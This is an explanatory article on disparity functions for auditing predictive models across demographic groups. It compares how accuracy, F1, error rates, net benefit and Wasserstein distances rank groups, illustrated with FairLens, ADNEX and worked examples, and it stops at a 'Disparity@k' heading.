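# Disparity functions for comparing model performance across groups: accuracy, F1 and distribution distances

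## How an audit scores and ranks groups

A disparity function gives each group in a dataset a number, called its disparity score, which measures how poorly a predictive model performs on that group. A group is any set of people or cases that share chosen attributes, such as women over 65, and one person can belong to many groups. Auditors of machine-learning models score all the groups, sort them, and examine the worst ones by hand. The choice of function matters because two sensible functions can rank different groups as worst.

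Auditors need the list because a model usually comes with one overall performance figure, which can hide much worse performance in some groups. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, trained an image-recognition network to tell men from women in photographs of faces. Its accuracy was 92.34% on UTKFace, a public dataset. They then grouped the photographs by combinations of demographic attributes and image conditions, such as lighting and image quality. Accuracy in the worst group was 65.91%, on a task where random guessing would get 50%.

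An auditor can hardly find that group by eye, because groups multiply quickly. With two genders and three types of insurance, an audit can fix each attribute at one value or leave it open, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, including the one that covers everybody. Every further attribute multiplies the total again, and *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists this exponential growth as a critical challenge in measuring unequal performance. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) had six identity attributes and still had 738 groups to test, even though they looked only at pairs of attribute values with at least 50 cases. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, point out that the best-known findings of unequal performance, such as racial gaps in the false alarms of recidivism predictors, involved a few large groups, where anybody could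 see the gap in a table. An auditor who has hundreds of groups and time to study perhaps five has to rely on a score.

### The FairLens pipeline

*FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2021) formalised this approach as a method for auditing clinical decision support systems, which suggest diagnoses or treatments to clinicians. In the paper's scenario, a hospital wants to check a commercial system before using it, and can send the system queries but cannot look inside. The paper demonstrates the method on Doctor AI, a neural network that uses the diagnosis codes from a patient's past admissions to predict the codes for the next one. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care patients in Boston. The model's overall recall@30 was 0.712, meaning that about 71% of the actual diagnoses at a visit were among the 30 that the model ranked most likely.

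The audit first splits the records by four attributes (gender, ethnicity, age bracket and insurance type), which produced 340 overlapping groups. It groups visits rather than patients because people grow older and change insurers between admissions. It excludes first visits because the model has no history to work from. None of the four attributes is an input to the model, and a hospital could also group visits by other attributes it records, such as education or job status.

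For each visit, the audit then gives the model the patient's earlier history and compares the predicted codes with those the hospital recorded. The disparity function combines these comparisons into one score per group, and the audit ranks the groups by score. An auditor would normally start with the top-ranked group, but FairLens also lets a domain expert pick a group for their own reasons.

Inspection means finding out what kind of mistake the model makes in the chosen group. For each diagnosis code, FairLens subtracts its relative frequency in the real records from its relative frequency in the predictions, then shows the three most over-predicted and the three most under-predicted codes. Among Asian patients over 65 (286 visits), the model predicted high blood pressure too often and heart valve disorders too rarely. Missing valve disorders is the more worrying error because they can need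 surgery.

The auditor can then ask what in the patients' histories drives such an error. FairLens marks each visit with a 1 if the model got the code wrong and a 0 if it got it right, then passes the wrong ones to an explanation program that returns if-then rules about past diagnoses. For the 19 patients whose valve disorder the model missed, a second program merged 19 rules into five, and in the final report, 13 of the 19 misses were explained by the absence of atrial fibrillation from the diagnoses at the last visit. This finding describes the model's inputs and is not a medical claim about heart disease. Panigutti and colleagues add that the method cannot locate the origin of a fault, which may lie in the training data or in the algorithm.

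Auditors do this detailed work only for selected groups, usually from the top of the ranking, so a poorly chosen disparity function leads them to examine the wrong groups.

Since 2021, some auditing methods have kept the same framework but changed its components. Aslam and colleagues score groups by plain accuracy, rank only groups above a minimum size, retrain the model to fix the faults they find, and then audit the same groups again. Rahul and colleagues focus more on false alarms. Audits of language models often flag a combination of identities when it fares worse than either identity alone. On synthetic data in which no combination had any special effect, that rule, with a standard permutation test, flagged an average of 66 of the 738 groups. Their own method, which compares each combination with the sum of its identities' separate effects and corrects for the number of tests, flagged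 an average of 0.09 groups.

### The disparity function itself

A disparity function d: Gₖ → sₖ assigns each group Gₖ a score sₖ. Panigutti and colleagues define disparity as the quantity that "separates a group from a target standard" on some measure of performance. FairLens includes standard classification measures, such as accuracy and F1, and functions that compare whole distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance. Auditors may also supply their own function, provided its results "can be used for ranking".

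For a prediction model, the natural target standard is perfect prediction. Panigutti and colleagues contrast this choice with the more common practice of measuring each group against another group, for which they cite a report from the US National Center for Health Statistics, *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* (Keppel, Pamuk and Lynch, 2005). The report is broader than that practice. Its definition has almost the same wording as the one in FairLens but refers to a "specified reference point", and the reference points it discusses include another group, the total population and a fixed target, which is the option FairLens uses.

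When each group is compared with a perfect score, an improvement in the model's performance for men doesn't change the score for women. A fixed target also has no sampling variation, as Keppel and colleagues note, whereas a reference group's result is an estimate. However, a perfect score may be harder to reach for some groups than for others because their cases are harder to predict.

### From risk scores to counts of errors

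Accuracy, F1 and the error rates are calculated from yes-or-no decisions, but many models instead produce a risk score, such as a 7% probability of cancer. Somebody then chooses a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the ADNEX model, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and can help doctors choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Doctors often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Each threshold leads to different decisions and errors from the same risk scores.

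At 10%, the 894 women in the validation data fall into four cells, which make up the confusion matrix:

| | Tumour malignant | Tumour benign |
|---|---|---|
| Model says high risk | 414 true positives (TP) | 164 false positives (FP) |
| Model says low risk | 20 false negatives (FN) | 296 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

| Measure | Formula | ADNEX at 10% |
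|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | (TP + FN) / all | 0.49 |
| True positive rate (recall, sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.95 |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 0.05 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.36 |
| True negative rate (specificity) | TN / (FP + TN) | 0.64 |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.79 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.82 |

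The base rate is the share of women who had a malignant tumour, regardless of what ADNEX predicted. Recall is the share of women with cancer whom ADNEX flagged (414 of 434), and precision is the share of flagged women who had cancer (414 of 578).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is closer to the lower of the two. Its formula leaves out true negatives, so the 296 women the model correctly classed as low risk have no effect on it. True negatives do count towards accuracy, and they can largely determine it when the outcome is rare. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of a classifier that predicts that nobody will die in a traffic accident in the next year. This classifier is highly accurate but useless for assessing risk.

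To use one of these measures as a disparity function, an auditor computes it separately for each group and makes sure that a higher score means worse service. Accuracy and F1 rise as service improves, so the auditor subtracts each from 1. ADNEX at the 10% threshold would then score 0.21 on accuracy and 0.18 on F1. False positive and false negative rates already rise as service worsens, so they need no change.

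Doctor AI fits this scheme less well because it predicts a set of diagnoses for each visit rather than a single yes or no. Panigutti and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of codes the model predicted for a group and the distribution of codes the group actually had. If the two distributions are pictured as piles of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it is carried.

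### Worst served, unequal, unfair

A ranking shows which group the model serves worst, but not how unequal the model is overall, since some group comes last even when all groups do nearly equally well. Lum and colleagues distinguish the base metric, which the auditor applies to each group, from a meta-metric, which combines the group results into one figure for the model. Accuracy can be a base metric, and the gap between the best and worst groups can be a meta-metric. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of speech AI, points out that listing only the results for each group leaves the combining step implicit, which makes studies harder to compare.

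The two questions can lead to different choices of model, because a smaller accuracy gap doesn't always mean higher accuracy for the worst group. Aslam and colleagues retrained their UTKFace network in several ways. Group DRO, a method that minimises the error of the worst-off group during training, cut the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy from 26.43 points to 16.68. A simpler method, which gives mistakes on rare groups more weight, left a larger gap of 18.51 points, but its worst-group accuracy was higher, at 74.19% against 72.73%. Part of Group DRO's smaller gap came from a fall in overall accuracy, from 92.34% to 89.41%. The worst groups are probably small (the original worst-group accuracy of 65.91% matches 29 correct answers out of 44), so the difference of about 1.5 points between the two methods may come from a single face.

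An inequality between groups is not necessarily unfair, though in health research the word "disparity" often suggests that it is. *Health Disparities and Cancer* notes that the term implies a sense of injustice, and cites the World Health Organization's phrase "unfair and avoidable differences". FairLens uses the word neutrally and leaves the auditor to decide whether a flagged gap is a real problem or a justified difference. Keppel and colleagues also define disparity without presuming that group membership causes the gap. For example, men and women differ in breast cancer deaths largely for genetic reasons, but they may differ in smoking for cultural, educational or economic ones. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Enock, 2026) presents a method for finding patient groups on which clinical models disagree. Enock describes the method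 as a tool for setting priorities, and says it cannot by itself establish that a model is biased or unsafe.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, go further and argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness. Groups differ in their features and outcomes, in health often because of unequal living conditions, so even a model that performs as well as possible for every group will generally perform better for some than for others. A model can also look accurate for every group in the audit and still systematically harm one of them in practice, if the data misrepresent the people on whom it will be used. They argue that fairness depends on what happens to people once somebody acts on the model's predictions and is not a property of the model itself, so a table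 of group scores does not contain the information needed to judge it.

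## Accuracy, F1 and error rates: how each ranks the same groups

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide who gets a scan for some disease, and an auditor scores the model on three groups of 1,000 people each. Half the people in group A have the disease, a tenth of those in group B, and three tenths of those in group C. These invented counts are easy to check by hand:

| | True positives (TP) | False negatives (FN) | False positives (FP) | True negatives (TN) |
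|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Group B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 850 |
| Group C | 270 | 30 | 120 | 580 |

The usual measures rank the groups in three different orders:

| Measure | A | B | C | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | A, C, B |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 | B, C, A |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | B, A, C |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.17 | A, C, B |
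| Precision | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.69 | B, C, A |

(The last two orders repeat earlier ones, and the Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual outcomes adds another, with C worst, because only in C does the number of people flagged differ from the number who are ill.)

Accuracy and F1 rank the groups in opposite order, so an auditor with time to study only one group would pick A by accuracy and B by F1. The worst group also depends on which error rate is used. B has the worst true positive rate because the model misses half the ill people in it, while A has the worst false positive rate because the model sends a fifth of its healthy people for a needless scan.

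### How the base rate enters

Most of the disagreement comes from the base rates. Write π for a group's base rate, T for its true positive rate and F for its false positive rate. In a group of n people, πn are ill and the model catches a share T of them, while (1−π)n are healthy and the model flags a share F of them. Putting these counts into the formulas gives

accuracy = πT + (1−π)(1−F)

F1 = 2πT / (π(1+T) + (1−π)F)

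Accuracy is therefore an average of two success rates, T among the ill and 1−F among the healthy, weighted by the shares of ill and healthy people in the group. In B, nine tenths of people are healthy, so the 94% success rate among them outweighs the 50% rate among the ill. B's accuracy of 0.90 is the highest of the three, but the hospital could match it without a model by calling everybody healthy. That rule would score only 0.50 in A and 0.70 in C.

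Balanced accuracy averages the two success rates, T and 1−F, with equal weight whatever the base rate. It is 0.80 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.86 for C, so B moves from best to worst.

F1 can fall with the base rate even when accuracy stays the same. Take a model with T = 0.8 and F = 0.2 in every group. In a group of 1,000 with 500 ill people, it catches 400 of them and flags 100 healthy people, so F1 is 0.80. In a group of 1,000 with 100 ill people, it catches 80 of them and flags 180 of the 900 healthy people, so F1 is 160/360, or 0.44. At a base rate of 1%, F1 would be 0.07. Accuracy is 0.80 in all three cases because the model correctly classifies 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people, so the proportion who are ill doesn't affect it.

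Recall is 0.80 in all these groups, so the fall in F1 comes entirely from precision, which drops from 0.80 at a base rate of 50% to 0.31 at 10%. Only healthy people can produce false alarms, so a group with a larger share of healthy people has more false alarms for each case caught. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) derives the limit of this effect for classifiers tested on the same data. For a fixed base rate π, ranking by F1 is the same as ranking by T / (F + π/(1−π)). As π approaches zero, this becomes T/F, which gives the same order as precision alone. As π approaches one, the ranking follows recall alone.

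A low F1 in a group where the disease is rare may mean that the model is worse for that group, or only that the group has few cases. Whether an auditor should adjust for rarity is a separate question, because the extra false alarms per case still affect the people who get them.

### What each measure leaves out

If the hospital adds 9,000 healthy people to group B and the model classifies them all as healthy, the group's accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Its F1 stays at 0.50 because F1 doesn't include true negatives.

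Ignoring true negatives is reasonable in information retrieval, where F1 comes from, because it matters little how many irrelevant documents a search engine correctly leaves out. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F∗*, say true negatives are also numerous and of little interest in fraud detection and record linkage (finding entries in different databases that refer to the same person). They give medical diagnosis as an example of a field where correct answers for both classes can matter. A true negative can spare a healthy person an invasive test, but F1 does not count it.

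Hand and colleagues also offer F∗, a version of F1 that is easier to interpret. It is TP / (TP + FP + FN), which equals F1 / (2 − F1). It always gives the same ranking as F1, since one rises whenever the other does. For B it is 50/150, so the model was right about one in three of the people who were ill, flagged or both. A and C score 0.67 and 0.64.

F1 implicitly trades off the two kinds of error. If a group's F1 is f, catching one more ill person offsets (2 − f)/f additional false alarms. In B, where f is 0.50, that is three false alarms. With 51 true positives, 49 false negatives and 53 false positives, F1 is 102/204, still 0.50. In A, where f is 0.80, one more caught case offsets only 1.5 false alarms. An auditor who ranks groups by F1 therefore weighs the two errors differently in different groups, using weights that nobody chose.

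Accuracy always gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. That is defensible when the two errors do about equal harm, as they might for the network that Aslam and colleagues trained to sort faces by gender, where either mistake is a wrong label on a photograph. Even then, the auditor should compare each group's accuracy with that of a rule that always predicts the more common outcome, because without that comparison the model appears to do well on group B.

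Each error rate covers only part of the group. The false negative rate (0.20 in A, 0.50 in B and 0.10 in C) is a sensible disparity function when a missed case does serious harm and a needless check does little. The false positive rate suits cases where being flagged is itself harmful, such as a fraud alert that freezes someone's benefits. A bad model can reach zero on either rate alone, by flagging everybody to avoid false negatives or nobody to avoid false positives. Van Calster and colleagues accept sensitivity and specificity as descriptive figures only if a study reports both.

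### Models that predict many labels

Doctor AI, the network in the FairLens demonstration, predicts a list of diagnoses for each hospital visit. Each diagnosis has its own confusion matrix in each group, and the auditor has to combine them. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all diagnoses. Micro F1 is a single score calculated from the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across all diagnoses.

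The choice can reverse a ranking. Here are two groups and two diagnoses, again with invented counts:

| | High blood pressure | Valve disorder | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | TP 80, FN 20, FP 20 (F1 0.80) | TP 1, FN 9, FP 1 (F1 0.17) | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Second group | TP 60, FN 40, FP 40 (F1 0.60) | TP 5, FN 5, FP 5 (F1 0.50) | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The first group is worse off by macro F1 and the second by micro F1. Valve disorders account for 10 of the 110 true diagnoses in each group but for half of the macro average. Macro F1 is the better choice if the auditor is most worried about missing a rare disease, and micro F1 if the concern is the typical prediction. Macro F1 is also less stable, because a few patients with a rare diagnosis can shift it a lot, and F1 is undefined for a label that neither occurs nor gets predicted in a group. *What the F-measure doesn't measure*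 (2015) also objects to macro-averaging across classes because F1 depends on a model's predictions as well as on the true classes.

Micro F1 equals accuracy when every case has exactly one true label and the model gives exactly one answer. This is because each wrong answer counts once as a false positive for the label the model gave and once as a false negative for the correct label. Reporting both figures for such a model adds no information beyond reporting one.

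Recall@k, the measure behind Doctor AI's overall score of 0.712, uses only the model's k most likely labels. Wrong labels lower the score only by taking places that correct ones could have filled. At k = 30, a visit with five recorded diagnoses can score a perfect 1.0 even though 25 of the predictions are wrong, while a visit with 40 can't score above 0.75, however good the model is. Groups whose members have many diagnoses, as older patients often do, may therefore appear badly served partly because their lists are too short.

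A group's recall also depends on how it is averaged across visits. Suppose a group has two visits, and the model finds both of the 2 true diagnoses in one and 10 of the 20 in the other. The average of the two visits' recalls is 0.75, but the pooled recall is 12/22, or 0.55, because pooling gives more weight to the sickest patients.

### Choosing by the harm of each error

In all the measures so far, the relative weight of the two errors comes from the formula. For net benefit, it comes from the people who make the decision. The auditor asks doctors for the lowest risk of disease at which they would order the scan, and this is the threshold t. Doctors who answer 20% accept up to five scans to find one ill person, which means four needless scans for each case found. They are treating a missed case as four times as harmful as a needless scan, so a false alarm gets a weight of t/(1−t), here 0.25:

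net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1−t)

At t = 0.2 the three groups score

- A: 0.400 − 0.100 × 0.25 = 0.375
- B: 0.050 − 0.050 × 0.25 = 0.0375
- C: 0.270 − 0.120 × 0.25 = 0.240

The score is measured in true positives per person. A's score means the model is as useful for group A as a test that finds 375 ill people per 1,000 tested and gives no false positives.

Van Calster and colleagues call a model clinically useful at a threshold only if its net benefit beats two policies that need no model. Scanning nobody has a net benefit of zero. Scanning everybody has a net benefit of π − (1−π) · t/(1−t), which is 0.375 in A, −0.125 in B and 0.125 in C. In A, the model's net benefit is also 0.375. It spares 400 healthy people a scan but misses 100 ill ones, and these cancel out because one missed illness counts as much as four unnecessary scans. The hospital could therefore scan everybody in A, the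 group with the best F1, and lose no net benefit. In B, the group with the worst F1, the model beats the better of the two policies by 37.5 true positives per 1,000 people, and in C it does so by 115.

These results depend on how much harm the doctors think a needless scan does. If they thought it did more, scanning everybody in A would look worse and using the model there would start to be worthwhile. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a decision curve, which plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that doctors consider reasonable.

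### Comparing groups by net benefit

Plain net benefit ranks B as the worst-served group by a wide margin, but most of that margin reflects the groups' different base rates more than the model's performance. A model that catches every case with no false alarms reaches the maximum net benefit, which equals the base rate. That maximum is 0.10 for B and 0.50 for A.

An auditor can correct for this in more than one way, and the corrections disagree:

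| At t = 0.2 | A | B | C | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | 0.375 | 0.0375 | 0.240 | B, C, A |
| Net benefit as a share of its maximum | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.80 | B, A, C |
| Shortfall from the maximum | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.060 | A, B, C |
| Gain over the better policy without a model | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.115 | A, B, C |

Standardised net benefit is net benefit as a share of its maximum. Van Calster and colleagues note that some analysts like it because its maximum is 1 in every population, while decision scientists object that it removes the base rate, which is part of a model's usefulness.

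The shortfall fits the FairLens idea of measuring each group against perfect prediction. It equals FN/n + (FP/n) · t/(1−t), the harm from the model's errors per member of the group, counted in missed cases. This harm is equivalent to 125 missed cases per 1,000 people in A and 62.5 in B. Dividing by the base rate gives the harm per ill person, which is 0.25 in A and 0.625 in B. A has more harm in total because it has five times as many ill people, but somebody who is ill is much worse off in B. The auditor has to decide which measure to rank by. A hospital that wants to prevent as much harm as possible would start with A, and one that wants every patient to have a similar chance of a correct diagnosis would start with B.

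The threshold has a fairly small effect on the shortfall ranking. If the hospital keeps the same decisions and changes only the weight, A stays worst unless a needless scan does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a missed case. B and C are nearly tied at t = 0.2 and swap ranks at about t = 0.22.

### Subgroup net benefit

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, trace the trouble with comparing groups to a term that the usual derivation drops. They start by giving each outcome a value: a for a true positive, b for a false positive, c for a false negative and d for a true negative. At the best threshold, treating and not treating are equally good, so t/(1−t) = (d−b)/(a−c). The average value per person then comes to

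d − (d−c)π + (a−c) × net benefit

The first two terms do not depend on the model, so analysts who compare models on the same people can leave them out. The second term depends on the group, however, because π differs between groups. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, but it does more harm in a group where more people are ill.

They put the term back and rescale, so that a healthy person left alone counts as 1 and an ill person left untreated counts as 0:

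subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 for a useless one to 1 for a complete cure. They suggest setting it to the relative risk reduction from trials. With λ = 1, the score is 1 minus the shortfall, which at t = 0.2 gives 0.875 for A, 0.9375 for B and 0.94 for C. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 0.69, 0.92 and 0.82, so C falls behind B.

Accuracy is a special case, with λ = 1 and t = 0.5. It is the right measure for the few diseases that doctors can cure completely and for which needless treatment does as much harm as a missed case.

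Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Their model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could offer a lifestyle programme to anybody with a risk above 15%. They set λ to 0.58, the programme's reported effect. Scores are per 10,000 people:

| Ethnic group | Nobody treated | With the model | Gain |
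|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The groups rank in the same order with and without the model. Asian participants rank last because they develop diabetes more often, but they also gain the most from the model, so ranking last doesn't mean the model serves them worst. Subgroup net benefit measures how well off a group is once the model is in use, which a health service may want to know, but it doesn't isolate the model's faults.

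Subgroup net benefit is more informative for comparing two models on the same group. A version of the diabetes model that did not use ethnicity underestimated the risk of Asian participants, and their subgroup net benefit was 32 points lower than with the version that did, which is more than half of the 55-point gain.

### The case against F1 and accuracy

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., 2025) assesses 32 performance measures for models that support medical decisions. The first test is whether a measure is proper, meaning that on average no model can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. The second is whether it has a clear focus, meaning that it either describes statistical performance or weighs the consequences of errors correctly. Seventeen measures pass both tests, fourteen pass one, and only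 F1 fails both. Accuracy fails the first test, except at a threshold of 50%.

An improper measure can get worse when a model's predicted risks are corrected, as accuracy and F1 did for the ADNEX model for ovarian tumours. The validation data contained 23% more cancers than the model predicted, so the researchers corrected its risks to make the average match the observed rate. At the 10% threshold, accuracy then fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, while net benefit barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.444. The reported rates imply that the corrected model flagged about 13 more cancers and about 105 more benign tumours, or roughly eight extra false alarms per extra cancer, which is within the limit of nine implied by a 10% threshold.

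The same thing could happen in an audit. If a model underestimates risk in one group and its developers fix the fault, the group may rank as worse served than before when the auditor uses accuracy or F1.

The guidance recommends four things for every study. One is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it. The others are a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed rates, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the disease. Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where true negatives can't be counted and F1 may still be reasonable.

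Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, tested F1 on a hypothetical cancer that 20% of patients have. Doctors would biopsy up to 10 patients to find one cancer, which is a threshold of 10%:

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 90% | 60% | 0.1111 |
| Sensitive | 90% | 60% | 51% | 0.1444 |
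| Highly sensitive | 95% | 50% | 48% | 0.1456 |
| Extremely sensitive | 99% | 47% | 48% | 0.1509 |

F1 is highest for the test that misses 40% of cancers, but the doctors would disagree with that ranking. Per 10,000 patients, the highly sensitive test leads to 900 more biopsies than the sensitive one and finds 100 more cancers. That is nine biopsies per extra cancer, which is within the doctors' limit.

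Assel and Vickers also tried Fβ, the general form of F1, in which β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. Values above 1 give recall more weight. F2 ranked the extremely sensitive test first but put the sensitive test above the highly sensitive one. F3 got the whole order right at a base rate of 20%. At 12.5%, F3 still ranked the extremely sensitive test first, although that test now required 11 extra biopsies for each extra cancer found compared with the sensitive test, one more than the doctors would accept. They conclude that nobody can sensibly fix β in advance, because the right value changes with the base rate.

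That conclusion is about choosing between tests in one population, which has a single base rate. It is, if anything, more serious for an audit, because each group has a different base rate and a β that suits one group will be wrong for others.

### What audits use, and how F1's defenders answer

Fairness research has relied heavily on the kinds of measure this guidance advises against. In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) searched the literature from 2014 to 2024 and found 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies. Only 18 were designed for healthcare. Of the 47 that compare a model's performance across groups, 26 depend on a decision threshold, and just one of those, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility.

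Matos and colleagues advise against comparing groups by accuracy or F1. They say accuracy is an improper measure and does not distinguish the two types of error. They accept error rates reported in pairs, and recommend AUROC for checking how well the model separates ill from healthy people in each group. They think subgroup net benefit is promising but want more evidence on how it behaves in practice.

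The critics are not independent of one another. Vickers, who introduced decision curves with Elkin in 2006, is an author of both the guidance and the paper on F scores, and Van Calster and Collins are authors of both the guidance and the review. Their arithmetic is correct and easy to check. Their view that a performance measure must reflect the consequences of medical decisions is a judgment, though, and it is less persuasive outside medicine or where nobody can name a threshold.

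*Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) takes a less strict view. It objects to condemning any measure in the abstract, because the properties that critics dislike may suit some questions and not others. It recommends starting from the problem and working out which properties matter. For the scan example, this again favours net benefit, but for a search engine it could well favour F1.

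Other defenders of F1 mostly compare it with accuracy. Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, cite a study of prenatal screening for trisomy, a chromosome disorder, in which most pregnancies were unaffected. Standard screening had high accuracy and a high AUROC despite poor sensitivity. Hsu and colleagues consider F1 more realistic for rare outcomes because it drops whenever sensitivity or precision is low. In Group B, for example, the model misses half the cases, which is reflected in its F1 of 0.50 but not in its accuracy of 0.90. This is a good reason to prefer F1 to accuracy when the outcome is rare, but it doesn't answer the objection that F1 weighs the errors arbitrarily. An auditor could also get the same warning from the false negative rate.

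Piérard and colleagues show that every Fβ score, including F1, satisfies a set of axioms for ranking by performance whatever the base rates, unlike the arithmetic and geometric means of precision and recall. But they also find that F1 is rarely the best compromise between precision and recall. They ranked about 60 image-processing methods on each of 53 videos. Precision and recall ordered about 62% of pairs of methods the same way. For the remaining pairs, F1 gave the same order as the best compromise only about 78% of the time, and the best β ranged from 0.29 to 22.79 across videos.

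They show that if one set of results beats another on both precision and recall, it also has a higher Fβ for every β, so the choice of β can affect the ranking only where precision and recall disagree. B has the lowest precision and the lowest recall of the three groups, so it ranks last for every β. A has higher precision than C but lower recall, and the two change places when β passes about 1.18. An auditor who switched from F1 to F2 would therefore see A fall from first place to second.

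## Distances between distributions: the Wasserstein distance and its alternatives

Accuracy, F1 and net benefit all depend on comparing each person's prediction with that person's outcome. A distribution distance uses only how often each value occurs in each of two sets of results, and gives one number for how far apart the sets are.

### The area between two curves

Suppose a model predicts how many nights patients will stay in hospital, and its predictions for one group are too short:

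| Nights | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of actual stays | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Running total, predictions | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Running total, actual stays | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap between running totals | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The running totals are values of the cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of results at or below a given value. Call this function F for the predictions and G for the actual stays. The Wasserstein-1 distance, or W₁, is the area between them:

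W₁ = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

The gap is 0.3 from one night to two and from two nights to three, so the area is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 nights.

The earth mover's calculation gives the same answer. The way to turn the predictions into the actual stays with the least work is to move 0.3 of the predictions from one night to three, a distance of two nights, for a total of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. No plan can take less work, because half the predictions are at one night but only a fifth of the stays are, so at least 0.3 has to cross from one night to two. By the same reasoning, at least 0.3 has to cross from two to three.

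Here W₁ equals the difference between the mean predicted stay (1.7 nights) and the mean actual stay (2.3), but it can be larger. If the model predicts two nights for everybody, and half the patients stay one night and half stay three, the means are equal. But W₁ is 1, because every prediction has to move by one night.

The area formula works only when the outcomes lie on a line, so it does not apply to diagnoses. The general definition uses a ground distance c(i, j) between outcome i and outcome j. A plan moves an amount m(i, j) of probability from each outcome i to each outcome j, and W₁ is the smallest sum of m(i, j) × c(i, j) over all pairs that any plan can achieve. The ground distance between two hospital stays is the difference in their lengths, in nights, but somebody has to choose the ground distance between two diagnoses.

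Auditors use the Wasserstein distance in two ways. FairLens compares predictions with true values within one group to try to measure error. Much of the fairness literature compares the model's scores in one group with its scores in another to measure how differently the model treats the two groups.

### Predictions against the truth in one group

For yes-or-no predictions, the natural ground distance between yes and no is 1. W₁ is then the gap between the share of people the model flags and the share who are ill, or |FP − FN| / n. For the three groups in the scan example:

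| | Flagged | Ill | W₁ | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Group B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Group C | 390 | 300 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

C has the worst score despite the highest balanced accuracy of the three. A and B both score zero, the best possible, although the model misses half the ill people in B.

They score zero because their false positives and false negatives cancel. In the extreme case, 100 people in a group of 1,000 are ill, and the model flags 100 people, all healthy. That gives TP 0, FN 100, FP 100 and TN 800. F1 and W₁ are both 0, which is the worst possible F1 but the best possible W₁.

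W₁ between predictions and outcomes can never exceed the average absolute error per person. This is because W₁ is the smallest average distance that any matching of predictions to outcomes can achieve, and pairing each prediction with the same person's outcome is one such matching. A large W₁ therefore guarantees a large average error, but errors can also be large when W₁ is small.

The problem is worse with predicted risks than with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 30% of a group are ill and the model gives everybody a risk of 30%, which is correct on average. All the predictions are at 0.3 and all the outcomes are at 0 or 1, so W₁ is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A model that gave a random 30% of people a risk of 1 and everybody else a risk of 0 would get a perfect score of 0.

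Cancellation does no harm if only the totals matter, for example when a hospital uses the predictions to decide how many scanners to buy. If individual patients matter, the auditor can calculate the distance for each person and then average. For yes-or-no predictions, that average is the error rate, which gives the same information as accuracy.

### Disparity@k

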